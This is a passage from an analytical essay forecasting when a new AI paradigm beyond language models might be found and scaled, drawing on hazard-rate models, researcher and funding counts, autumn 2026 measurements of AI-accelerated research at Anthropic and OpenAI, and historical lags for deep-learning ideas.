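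A forecaster can put research effort into the hazard rate. If the chance of finding the idea in a given year is proportional to L^λ in that year, then

P(found by t) = 1 − exp(−k · ∫₀ᵗ L(s)^λ ds)

L(s) is the effort s years from now as a multiple of today's, and k is the hazard rate at today's effort. The example sets k to 4.2% a year, the rate that the count of past advances gave for an idea about as big as the transformer. If effort grows 20% a year, L(s) is 1.2^s and the integral is (1.2^(λt) − 1) / (λ · ln 1.2).

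The value of λ is uncertain. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation would affect the economy, uses 0.4 for software research in one calculation and 0.14 in another. The table compares 0.4 with no duplication.

| Effort | λ | Chance within 5 years | Chance within 10 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at today's level | any | 19% | 34% | 16 years |
| Grows 20% a year | 0.4 | 23% | 46% | 11 years |
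| Grows 20% a year | 1 | 29% | 70% | 8 years |

More effort makes little difference in the next few years because it will not have had time to build up, but by the tenth year the result depends heavily on λ.

This formula has no φ, so it assumes that the missing idea gets no harder to find. If difficulty grows as fast as L^λ, the first row of the table applies even though the workforce is growing. The value of k causes an error in the other direction because it is an average over 71 years, and for most of that time the field was far smaller than it is now. If effort matters, today's rate should be above that average. The gaps between the steps on Alexander's list have shrunk from as much as 43 years to two, as we would expect if rising effort speeds up progress, but the latest steps are also smaller.

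The formula fails for very large increases in effort. With a million times today's effort and λ at 0.4, it gives a median wait of 24 days, which is less time than a large training run can take. Ho and Whitfill make the same criticism of the Jones model, which puts no limit on how much research people can do in parallel, although experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The missing limit hardly matters at 20% growth a year, but it would if most researchers were AI systems.

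### Counting researchers and papers

The leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at these companies, including people who do no research, doubled or tripled each year between 2023 and 2025. Some of the new researchers came from universities and other companies, so the field grew more slowly than the leading companies.

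Papers are easier to count than researchers. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) gives the number submitted each month to arXiv, the server where most AI researchers post their work.

| Month | Submissions | Average growth per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 | |
| September 2024 | 20,569 | 10% |
| September 2026 | 40,363 | 40% |

These totals cover every subject on the server, including physics and mathematics. 闻乐 (2026) reported for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI that submissions in the artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026, while other categories roughly doubled.

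The number of AI researchers is very unlikely to have also grown sixfold in two years. Boboris attributes part of the increase to AI tools that make papers quicker to produce. According to 闻乐, the server's staff complained about weak papers, some with very little content and others presenting one slice of a larger study. On October 1 the server limited everyone to two submissions a month. Submissions still reached a record 42,152 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The 10% annual growth before 2024 is probably a better guide to research effort than the 40% since then, though the 10% figure covers all subjects and so may be too low for AI.

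Ho and Whitfill also point out that ideas cross between areas, so counting papers in one area can miss relevant research. For example, the transformer's residual connections, which let information skip past layers of a network, owe much to work on computer vision. The idea that critics think is missing could also come from a field that nobody counts.

Extra researchers also need computers for their experiments. Ho and Whitfill guess that AI companies spend about two thirds of their research money on computing, and they use that share to estimate how much computing contributes to research. On that assumption, doubling the number of researchers without buying more computers raises effective effort by only about 26%, since 2^(1/3) is about 1.26. The lack of extra computers should matter less if the missing algorithm needs as little computing as Byrnes expects.

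### Money behind the alternatives

Several companies founded to look beyond today's language models raised large sums in 2026. Most of the figures come from Transformer, and the AMI Labs figures come from Tech Times.

| Company | Raised | Valuation | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | $1.03 billion | $3.5 billion before the investment | World models that predict embeddings |
| World Labs | $1 billion | $5 billion | World models that generate scenes |
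| Ineffable Intelligence | Over $1 billion | Not given | Learning from experience |
| Odyssey | $310 million | $1.45 billion | World models that generate video |
| Unreasonable Labs | $13.5 million | Not given | Language models combined with symbolic reasoning |

These rounds add up to about $3.35 billion. LeCun would probably leave out World Labs and Odyssey, whose models generate pixels. The total excludes work inside large companies. Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft have world-model projects, and OpenAI recently hired Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, to study new architectures. The budgets for this work are not public.

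Spending on language models is far larger than spending on the search for a new paradigm. Chan and colleagues report that the leading AI companies are investing more, as a share of the American economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program combined. Since the economy is many times larger than in the 1940s, the sum must be well above the Manhattan Project's $23 billion. The comparison overstates the gap in research spending, though, because much of the money pays for data centers that serve customers.

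By June 2026, AMI Labs had raised roughly $86 million for each of its dozen or so people, so money may not be the main constraint on a small company with a new idea. At first, AMI Labs will be limited by how many people it can hire who understand its approach, and later, if the approach works, by the cost of scaling it up.

### Whether language models crowd out the search

Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that the growing number of researchers roughly cancels out the growing difficulty of ideas, so advances arrive at a fairly constant rate. The Jones model predicts this for a field whose workforce grows steadily, and the history of computer chips fits it. He adds that the number of AI researchers has grown faster than the number in any earlier science, and that the next paradigm should therefore come sooner than Lindy's law suggests. That prediction depends on how long such growth can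 last. Companies cannot keep doubling their staff every year, and if r is about 1, when hiring slows, progress will slow roughly in proportion.

Alexander expects the laboratories to spend a few months trying the proposals they already have if scaling stalls, but not to risk pursuing them while language models keep improving. On his account, the big companies' money does little to shorten W until scaling stalls, and the successes of 2026 have delayed the stall.

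It is also unclear whether a few months is enough to test the proposals. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the scale of the largest models, but researchers can already make some predictions from very small ones. A laboratory in a hurry could also easily reject an idea like Javed's, which he expects to perform worse at first and better later.

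Critics of language models think the concentration of money and talent has already done harm. François Chollet told Patel in June 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress toward AGI by perhaps five to ten years, because the leading laboratories had stopped publishing their best research and language models had drawn attention away from everything else. Sutskever similarly complained in 2025 that scaling had led everyone to do the same thing and that there were now more companies than ideas.

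LeCun has called the belief that scaling will produce human-level intelligence a "delusion", and in 2024 he advised students who wanted to build the next generation of AI not to work on language models. Sutton said in 2025 that AI had to some extent lost its way as it became a huge industry. LeCun, Sutton and Chollet all have an interest in the argument, since each is working on an alternative. Chollet's estimate also looks weaker now, because progress in the kind of models he had criticized led him to halve his own forecast a year later.

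Some independent evidence suggests that research has narrowed. In 2020, Joel Klinger and two colleagues analyzed AI papers on arXiv and found that the variety of topics had stopped growing, and that work involving companies was less varied than work at universities. Johan Chu and James Evans found in 2021 that when a scientific field becomes very large, citations concentrate on papers that are already famous and new ideas have trouble getting noticed. Both studies predate ChatGPT, so neither shows how much language models have affected the variety of research.

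In the Jones model, researchers on the same approach duplicate some of each other's work if λ is below 1, so spreading them across approaches can speed up discovery. If λ is 0.4, moving half of the researchers on one approach to a second that is equally promising raises the combined rate of discovery by about 52%. Even an approach only a fifth as promising as the other should get about 6% of the researchers. If λ is 1, spreading them out gains nothing, and everyone should work on the most promising approach.

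Work on alternatives can grow even while their share of total effort shrinks. If total effort grows 20% a year, work on alternatives still grows as long as their share falls by less than about 17% a year, a rate that would halve the share in a little under four years. The money for alternatives has clearly increased, and the success of language models probably helped, since it made investors willing to put a billion dollars into companies with no product. It is harder to tell whether more people are working on alternatives, because the available counts do not separate them from everyone else in AI.

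## Whether AI systems will find the new paradigm

The estimates of the discovery time W so far assume that people do the searching. AI systems now do part of the research at the companies that build them. If these systems could also find the missing idea, AGI might arrive soon even if language models never become AGI themselves.

### Why a limited model might still find it

Anyone forecasting in the new-paradigm branch assumes that language-model methods cannot produce a system able to do essentially all intellectual work. Inventing learning methods is part of that work, so the assumption also lowers how much help they should expect from language models in finding the new paradigm. Someone who thinks that finding it takes general intelligence has to conclude that language models won't do it, because a language model that did would be an AGI, and the forecast would belong in the scaling branch.

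On these forecasts, language models can find the new paradigm only if doing so takes less than general intelligence, which is quite possible. Evolution produced the brain's learning algorithm without any intelligence, by keeping small changes that worked. But it took hundreds of millions of years, so its success is encouraging only if each trial takes little time and compute. AI systems also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis while lacking abilities that most adults have, so solving a very hard intellectual problem does not always require broad abilities.

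How much AI systems could help find a new paradigm depends on what a critic thinks they lack. LeCun's main complaint is that language models understand the physical world badly, but a model with that weakness could still be good at designing and testing algorithms. The lack of continual learning, which worries Sutton and Karpathy, would be a bigger obstacle, because a research project can last for months and depends on remembering what failed. Byrnes thinks language models rely on what people have already worked out, which would be the most serious limit unless the needed idea is already in an obscure paper. Finding it would then mostly require reading and testing, which suits language models well.

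### Measurements from autumn 2026

The most thorough measurement came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing and staff numbers. METR's main estimate, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), was that Anthropic's models had improved at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as measured by an index that combines many benchmark scores. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, it got 1.4.

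METR guessed that AI assistance caused about 80% of the speed-up. On a simple reading, progress would have run at about 1.2 times the old rate without that help, and AI raised it to about 1.9 times. Outsiders can't check this guess because, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

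The assessment tracks only language models on tasks with clear answers, so it measures improvement within the present approach and provides little evidence about whether AI can invent a new one. The most relevant finding is METR's report that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

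AI may also have contributed less to the speed-up than METR thought. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a page of comments that is still updated, points out that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024. OpenAI introduced large-scale RL for reasoning that year, and AI agents were not yet good enough to explain the change. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so their speed-up may be the same one-time gain, only later. METR partly agrees about the timing. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), it thinks that factors other than AI probably played a larger role in late 2025 than they do now.

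In September, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). "Led" means Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

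Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this figure as a measure of how much of the research AI performs. The figure weights each task by the time a person would need, which makes it a poor measure of discovery. If a researcher thought of a new learning method in one afternoon and a team then spent a year building it, the idea would get almost no weight. Claude's share could therefore rise to 90% while people still came up with every important idea.

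OpenAI's evidence bears more directly on where research ideas come from. In its September post *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

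OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often agents finish the research tasks staff give them without needing further help.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents may have improved less than these figures suggest. The Rundown AI points out that the mix of tasks changed, so researchers may have just learned what to delegate. Results also varied with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

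These percentages measure how well agents carry out other people's ideas. OpenAI also interviewed its researchers about where the ideas came from. They credited humans with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their edge in ideas. The researchers' account of Codex's role is the best evidence from the autumn that AI has contributed something original to AI research. But the insights improved pretraining, the method that critics want to replace.

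METR's other measurement, from late November, covers only pretraining. It uses the pretraining loss that OpenAI had published for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, in this case in some of OpenAI's own code kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast.

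The change may have a cause other than AI help. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its researchers kept having ideas. Greg Brockman described a model code-named Spud, from about the time of the change, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, the company fixed its problems with pretraining, applied a backlog of ordinary human research and then caught up on computing power. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but thinks it is the default explanation that other theories have to improve on.

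Whatever caused the fall, loss is the measurement least able to detect a new paradigm. It measures how well a model predicts what people write, and critics mainly object that this is the wrong thing to learn. An agent of the kind Sutton wants could be far more intelligent than GPT-6.2 Astra and still predict human code badly. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, adds in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on the RL stage. Kaplan nevertheless considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

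### What a faster pace means in each branch

Some forecasters have extrapolated these trends to very early dates. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of the year.

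These dates assume that improving language models leads to superintelligence, so they belong to the scaling branch. If it doesn't, the same acceleration takes the models to their limit sooner. If Alexander is right that the laboratories won't try other proposals until scaling stalls, they would start trying them four years earlier if the models reached their limit in 2028 instead of 2032.

Strong results from AI researchers also lower p, the probability that a new paradigm is needed. For a forecaster who starts with p at 50% and thinks the autumn 2026 results were twice as likely if language-model methods suffice, p falls to 33%. Much of the effect on the overall forecast comes from this drop in p, and a forecaster who also cuts W sharply because of the results should have a separate reason.

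### Computing for experiments

AI systems could supply a great deal of research labor, but someone has to test the ideas, and tests take computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model proposed by Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (computing for experiments)^0.45

If labor doubles and computing stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.5. Ho and Whitfill assume that computing is two thirds of the input, which gives labor a smaller exponent, one third. The table shows the wait for a new paradigm under both exponents, starting from the earlier hazard rate of 4.2% a year, if that rate rises in proportion to the speed of research.

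| Research labor | Speed (exponent 0.55) | Median wait | Speed (exponent 1/3) | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 1 | 16 years | 1 | 16 years |
| 2 times | 1.5 | 11 years | 1.3 | 13 years |
| 10 times | 3.5 | 4.6 years | 2.2 | 7.6 years |
| 100 times | 12.6 | 1.3 years | 4.6 | 3.5 years |

Even the smaller exponent leaves room for a large effect, but the table is optimistic in treating an AI agent as equal to a human researcher in every part of the work. If choosing what to try takes 40% of the time needed to find the idea, and AI can speed up only the rest, the wait can never fall below 40% of its original length. A median of 16 years could fall only to about six, however many agents were working.

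Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, infers from the doubled pace at Anthropic that METR's results rule out the most pessimistic view of computing, in which extra labor achieves almost nothing unless computing grows with it. He thinks shortages of computing may still slow progress later. Tadepalli attributes more of the speed-up to computing. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more computing for their experiments, and after accounting for this, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the speed-up below 50%.

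Davidson also mentions algorithms that prove useful only at large scale. If the missing idea is one of these, thousands of AI agents running small experiments could wrongly reject it. But if Byrnes is right about the hardware, a computing shortage hardly matters. He expects the new paradigm to come from researchers who play with toy models and publish the results, and AI agents could run millions of such experiments. His view of the hardware therefore makes AI help more valuable, so his doubt about that help has to rest entirely on limits to the ideas language models can come up with.

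### Byrnes's comparison with PyTorch

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes responds to people who expect language-model agents to discover the new paradigm. He agrees that the models will probably help, but says researchers have always had helpful tools, such as PyTorch (a software library for building neural networks), arXiv and Google. He does not expect language models to be fundamentally different.

If he is right, a forecaster needs no special adjustment for AI help. Every generation of researchers had better tools, so the historical rate of advances already includes their effect. PyTorch and arXiv, for example, made AI research much faster, and the 4.2% comes from a record that includes that speedup.

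The comparison fit the models of June 2025, when he wrote it, better than those of late 2026. By then, AI systems were credited with leading a quarter of a company's research and helping generate a key insight, which nobody would say of PyTorch. But parts of his view have held up. OpenAI's researchers criticized their agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop", and people were still deciding which directions to pursue, which may be most of the problem in finding a new paradigm.

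Byrnes adds that he isn't sure he would care if language models did find the new paradigm almost by themselves. He worries about the world after the discovery and thinks other researchers are already handling the period before it. That is a reasonable way to choose what to work on, but someone forecasting dates can't ignore the possibility, since it could make AGI arrive several years earlier.

AI help may matter most at small companies with unusual ideas. AMI Labs, which is short of people but not of money, could pay for AI agents that do the work of hundreds of programmers, without having to recruit that many people. The large companies run far more agents, but they use most of them to improve language models.

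### Proofs as evidence of originality

Recent results in mathematics are the strongest reason to expect more than tool-like help. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement credits the model with helping to solve long-standing open problems and reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. On October 6, the company released a collection of results by an internal model, many with formal proofs. After the Riemann hypothesis result in November, the general claim that language models cannot find what experts have missed is no longer tenable.

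A conjecture is an unusually convenient target, though. The Riemann hypothesis has an exact statement, and a program could check every step of an attempted proof. Nobody can say exactly what a new paradigm would have to do. The nearest equivalent to a proof checker is training a system and testing it, which costs much more and can give misleading results. An agent that kept only what improved its score would also discard an idea like Javed's.

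Even in mathematics, OpenAI withdrew three of its October manuscripts the next day, after a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and revised fourteen others. Claims about learning methods have no formal checker, so a large number of AI-generated proposals would contain more mistakes and take longer to sort out.

Some of the critics' own problems are closer to mathematics than this suggests. Step 2 of the Alberta Plan is to build a network that keeps creating useful new features as it learns. A program can test much of this by feeding a small network a long stream of changing tasks and measuring how well it learns new ones and how much it forgets. These experiments take little compute. If AI agents can make conceptual advances in learning methods, continual learning is a likely place for the first one, and a success there would shorten Sutton's timeline more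 than LeCun's. There is no comparable test for LeCun's missing configurator, because nobody has specified in detail what it should do.

### How to recognize a new learning method

A change in the relationship between computing and performance would be better evidence that an AI system had found a new paradigm than lower loss or a higher benchmark score, which tuning an old method also produces. Byrnes cites a 2020 paper on scaling laws that plotted this relationship for transformers and for LSTMs, an older type of network, and found separate curves. A tuned transformer should need less computing to reach the same loss, but its abilities should still resemble those of a larger ordinary transformer. A new method should do something the old one cannot do at any affordable size, such as learning a new job over several weeks without losing its earlier skills.

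Investigators would also need to establish that the AI had the idea. Language models have read most of the published literature, so a proposal that looks original may repeat a forgotten paper from the 1990s. Reviving that paper could still produce the new paradigm, but it would be evidence of good searching rather than invention. Investigators would need the agents' logs to see whether a person had suggested the direction, and a count of the failed attempts. One success in a million attempts would suggest that the agents were searching almost blindly and that the next discovery would take about as many attempts.

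Laboratories could run a more direct test now by training a model only on text from before 2017, giving it the kind of computers researchers had then, and asking it to improve on the translation systems of the time. If it came up with something like the transformer, that would be good evidence that language models can make an advance of that size. A failure would mean less, because a model trained on so much less text would be weaker than today's.

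The public may not see such evidence when it first appears. Anthropic removed material from METR's assessment because the material could speed up other developers, and a description of a new learning method would do that more than almost anything else.

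## From idea to scaled system in deep learning

The discovery time W ends and the scale-up time S begins when researchers find the missing idea. Byrnes expects S to be close to zero, but the history of fusion shows S can last for decades. The history of deep learning is a closer guide than either, because researchers have taken many of its ideas from a first paper to the leading systems of the day.

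### Nine ideas and their lags

The table gives three dates for each idea. The first statement is the earliest publication of the core method. The convincing result is the one that made the idea hard for other researchers to ignore. Use at scale begins when one of the field's leading systems, or a product with millions of users, relies on the idea. The research lag is the time from the first statement to the convincing result, and the scaling lag is the time from the convincing result to use at scale.

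| Idea | First statement | Convincing result | Use at scale | Research lag | Scaling lag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1970, Linnainmaa's thesis | 1986, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams | 2012, AlexNet | 16 | 26 | 42 |
| Convolutional networks | 1979, Fukushima's Neocognitron | 1989, LeCun's digit reader | 2012, AlexNet | 10 | 23 | 33 |
| LSTM | 1997, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber | 2009, handwriting contests | 2016, Google Translate | 12 | 7 | 19 |
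| Attention and transformers | 2014, attention for translation | 2017, the transformer | 2020, GPT-3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Diffusion models | 2015, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues | 2020, Ho, Jain and Abbeel | 2022, Stable Diffusion | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Learning from human feedback | 2017, simulated robots and Atari games | 2020, summaries of text | 2022, ChatGPT | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Mixture of experts | 1991, Jacobs and colleagues | 2017, Shazeer and colleagues | 2021, Google's Switch Transformer | 26 | 4 | 30 |
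| Chain of thought | 2021, "scratchpads" | 2022, Google's prompting experiments | 2024, OpenAI's o1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Deep RL | 1992, TD-Gammon | 2013, DeepMind's Atari player | 2016, AlphaGo | 21 | 3 | 24 |
| **Median** | | | | **10** | **3** | **19** |
| **Middle five of the nine** | | | | **3–16** | **2–7** | **6–30** |

An LSTM is a neural network that can retain information over long sequences. A diffusion model learns to remove noise, and makes images by removing it step by step. A mixture of experts has many specialized parts but runs only a few of them on each input.

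Many of these dates are judgment calls. The dates for backpropagation, convolutional networks and LSTM mostly follow *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (Schmidhuber, 2013), in which Schmidhuber looks for the earliest version of each idea and features his own laboratory heavily. Backpropagation and convolutional networks also reached scale in the same system, AlexNet, so they are not independent cases.

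The average total in the table, about 19 years, agrees well with a separate count by Alexander Wissner-Gross. In his list of AI breakthroughs, which *Datasets Over Algorithms* (Quanto, 2016) discusses, an average of about 18 years passed between the proposal of a key algorithm and the breakthrough that used it.

The nine lags measure the time from an idea to the first large system built on it, and none of them ends in AGI. The transformer has been in use at scale for six years and, if the critics are right about language models, still hasn't led to AGI. S will therefore be longer if the first large system built on a new idea falls short of AGI.

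### Where the clock starts

The choice of start date affects the estimated time from idea to scaled system more than any other decision. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes counts five years from 2018, when he says language models did not exist, to GPT-4 in 2023. A forum user who argued with him about AGI by 2032 counted about 41 years from backpropagation to AlexNet, and 73 from the first mathematical model of a neural network in 1943 to AlphaGo's victory in 2016. The arithmetic is roughly correct in all three cases.

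It is hard to date the start of even a single idea. Control engineers understood the method behind backpropagation by 1962, according to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), and Linnainmaa described it in 1970 without mentioning neural networks. In 1974 Paul Werbos suggested using it to train neural networks, but he published that application only in 1981. The lag to AlexNet in 2012 is 50 years from 1962, 42 from 1970, 38 from 1974 and 31 from 1981.

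A forecaster can settle this by making S start wherever W ends. If W ends when the idea first appears in a paper that few people take seriously, S includes both the research lag and the scaling lag, and the median is 19 years. If W ends when the idea produces a convincing result, S includes only the scaling lag, and the median is three years. Byrnes's S is very short because he starts it even later, when the new system does something that language models can't.

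In his list of past advances, which many estimates of W use, Alexander dates the transformer by its paper, but human feedback and chain of thought by their first successful products. If he dated those two by when they were first stated, human feedback would move from 2022 to 2017 and chain of thought from 2024 to 2021. Anyone who takes W from his list and then adds a full 19 years for S is counting some years twice.

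### What filled the lags

The longest scaling lags came from unsuitable hardware. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that research ideas often win because they suit the available computers, whatever their other merits. Ordinary processors fetch data from memory through a single narrow channel, which makes them slow at the large matrix multiplications that neural networks depend on. Graphics chips do many simple calculations at once, but they were designed for video games, and researchers began to train networks on them only in the 2000s. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

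Schmidhuber gives an even clearer example. In 2010 his group set a record for reading handwritten digits by running a larger network on graphics chips. They used plain backpropagation, which was by then forty years old, and no recent training tricks.

Programming tools also caused some of the delay. Hooker notes that the main AI languages until the mid-1990s, LISP and Prolog, were good for writing logical rules but clumsy for neural networks. Researchers building neural networks mostly had to write them in low-level code.

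Data explains another part of the lag. Wissner-Gross found that breakthroughs came, on average, less than three years after the release of the key dataset they used, one-sixth of the lag from the algorithm. AlexNet fits this pattern, since it learned from ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs released in 2009. The comparison overstates the importance of data, though, because people often build a dataset once a method is nearly ready for it.

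In some cases the missing piece was a small technical fix. By the early 1990s researchers knew that deep networks were hard to train with backpropagation, and in 1991 Schmidhuber's student Sepp Hochreiter worked out that this was because the correction signal shrinks or explodes as it passes back through many layers. LSTM solved this for sequences in 1997. Similarly, the 2020 paper that made diffusion models convincing kept the 2015 framework and mainly simplified what the network had to predict.

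Geoffrey Hinton, in an interview quoted in *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), recalled that the machine-learning community "really lost interest" in backpropagation after a rival method, the support vector machine, did better at reading handwritten digits. Psychologists kept working with backpropagation. Werbos's delay in publishing was probably also due to low interest in AI, according to *Neural Networks Regularization Through Representation Learning* (2018).

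The effects of neglect and of limited hardware are hard to separate. Backpropagation did worse than support vector machines on the computers and small datasets of the 1990s, so researchers who dropped it were responding sensibly to the evidence they had. A new paradigm could do worse than language models today for the same reasons.

### Whether progress depends on growing computing power

If better algorithms work well only on bigger computers, the record above may reflect the growth of computing as much as the ideas. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this for language models. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms cut the computation needed for the same performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main improvements of the period, and at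 that scale the improvements together cut computation by a factor of only about eight.

The gain from replacing LSTMs with transformers grew with the size of the training run, from about 8-fold at an easy performance target to 29-fold at a harder one. Extending the trend to the computing budgets of 2023 gives a 352-fold gain, which is a long extrapolation because the largest model in the experiments had about 29 million parameters. A 2022 correction to how developers divide computing between model size and training text multiplies the gain by 3.7, and all the other improvements multiply it by 2.6, for a total of about 3,400-fold.

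Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the same results to compare efficiency gains from 2017 to 2025 with and without growth in computing. Efficiency improved about 21,400-fold as computing grew, but would have improved 155-fold, nearly all of it from the transformer, if every training run had been held at 10¹⁸ operations. Forethought thinks even this comparison understates the role of scale, because other studies find that mixtures of experts also help more in larger runs.

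For S, this favors anyone with a large data center. A small group that discovers a method like the transformer sees only part of its advantage, and a large company that then tries it sees the rest almost at once. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody invented the transformer until 2026. At today's scale, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM by an obvious margin.

Small experiments may also mislead. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) tested several known improvements on a small model. Those that depend on large-scale computing, which include the most valuable improvements of recent years, did nothing or made the model slightly worse. Epoch AI's *how fast can algorithms advance capabilities* likewise reports that the most useful innovations in DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about a tenth of the chip-hours of Meta's comparable Llama model, worked best at scale.

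However, the transformer was already clearly better than its rivals on hardware that a university could afford, even though it is the idea with the strongest known dependence on scale. Barnett (2025) calculates in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* that all the training runs in the 2017 transformer paper took about 4×10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight graphics chips. Barnett also examined 36 innovations used in two leading open models and found that about half would have been possible with no more computing than OpenAI used to train GPT-2. These figures leave out failed attempts and later full-scale tests, so discovery took more computing than they suggest.

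### Byrnes on how little refinement mattered

After Greenblatt challenged him on how long a simple idea takes to refine, Byrnes looked at the same history. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he concludes that the transformer was a very important step and that all later changes to the core learning algorithm have together added less than a factor of ten since 2018, or about 30% a year. Other gains came from better data, longer context windows, and engineering that fits the software to particular chips. He thinks the engineering gains have a ceiling, because a chip cannot run at more than 100% of its capacity.

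He checks this against nanochat, a small model by Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000, and training nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggests how the factor might break down:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithm) × 2.5 (engineering) × 8 (better data) = 600

Byrnes chose these numbers to show that his account could fit the total, so they are not independent evidence for it. He also writes that he is not remotely an expert on the subject.

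Byrnes expects even less refinement for brain-like AGI, which he thinks would rely much less on data and computing. LeCun's models do depend on their training data, so they would still need the largest factor in Byrnes's example.

The analysis weakens one argument for a long S. If refining a new core algorithm makes it ten or so times more compute-efficient, a company with a hundred times more chips than the inventors can skip the refinement and use more chips instead.

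### Whether the scaling is already done

Alexander makes this argument most directly in Astral Codex Ten. He writes that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, which the industry has now done. If someone finds a new paradigm in 2030, he argues, any leading laboratory willing to bet on it could quickly provide enough computing power to train a model the size of a human brain. Byrnes adds that companies had to build huge data centers and train a large pool of experts in parallel computing between 2018 and 2023, and that both can be used for the next paradigm from the start.

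The arithmetic supports them. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips can perform roughly 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, which real training runs never reach, it would repeat the training of GPT-3 in

3×10²³ ÷ 10²⁰ = 3,000 seconds, or 50 minutes

and that of GPT-4 in a little over two days. Greenblatt expects early versions of a new method to need perhaps a thousand times as much computing as a human brain uses in a lifetime. On the 3×10²³ estimate for a lifetime, the same cluster would need about 35 days. Even the wasteful version that Greenblatt describes would therefore fit inside data centers that companies already run.

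Alexander's account of the five years is a little too simple, though. GPT-3 came out in 2020 and ChatGPT in late 2022. Much of the work between them went into training the model on human feedback so that it would follow instructions, and buying more chips would not have taught it to do this.

Chain of thought is a better test of his argument because it didn't require a new industry. In January 2022 Google researchers showed that it helped language models solve more problems. The data centers, staff and base models already existed, but OpenAI did not release o1 until September 2024. Human feedback and diffusion models also took about two years to go from a convincing result to wide use. All three were additions to existing systems or much smaller projects than AGI, so two years looks more like a minimum for S than a typical value. S could be shorter if a company saw the idea's importance at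 once and AI agents did much of the engineering, which they could not do in 2022.

A new paradigm may need new data, and extra chips don't help a method that has nothing to learn from. This argument is strong against LeCun's and Sutton's programs, which need video or experience of acting that someone has to record or generate. It is weak against Byrnes's program, because his system would need far less data.

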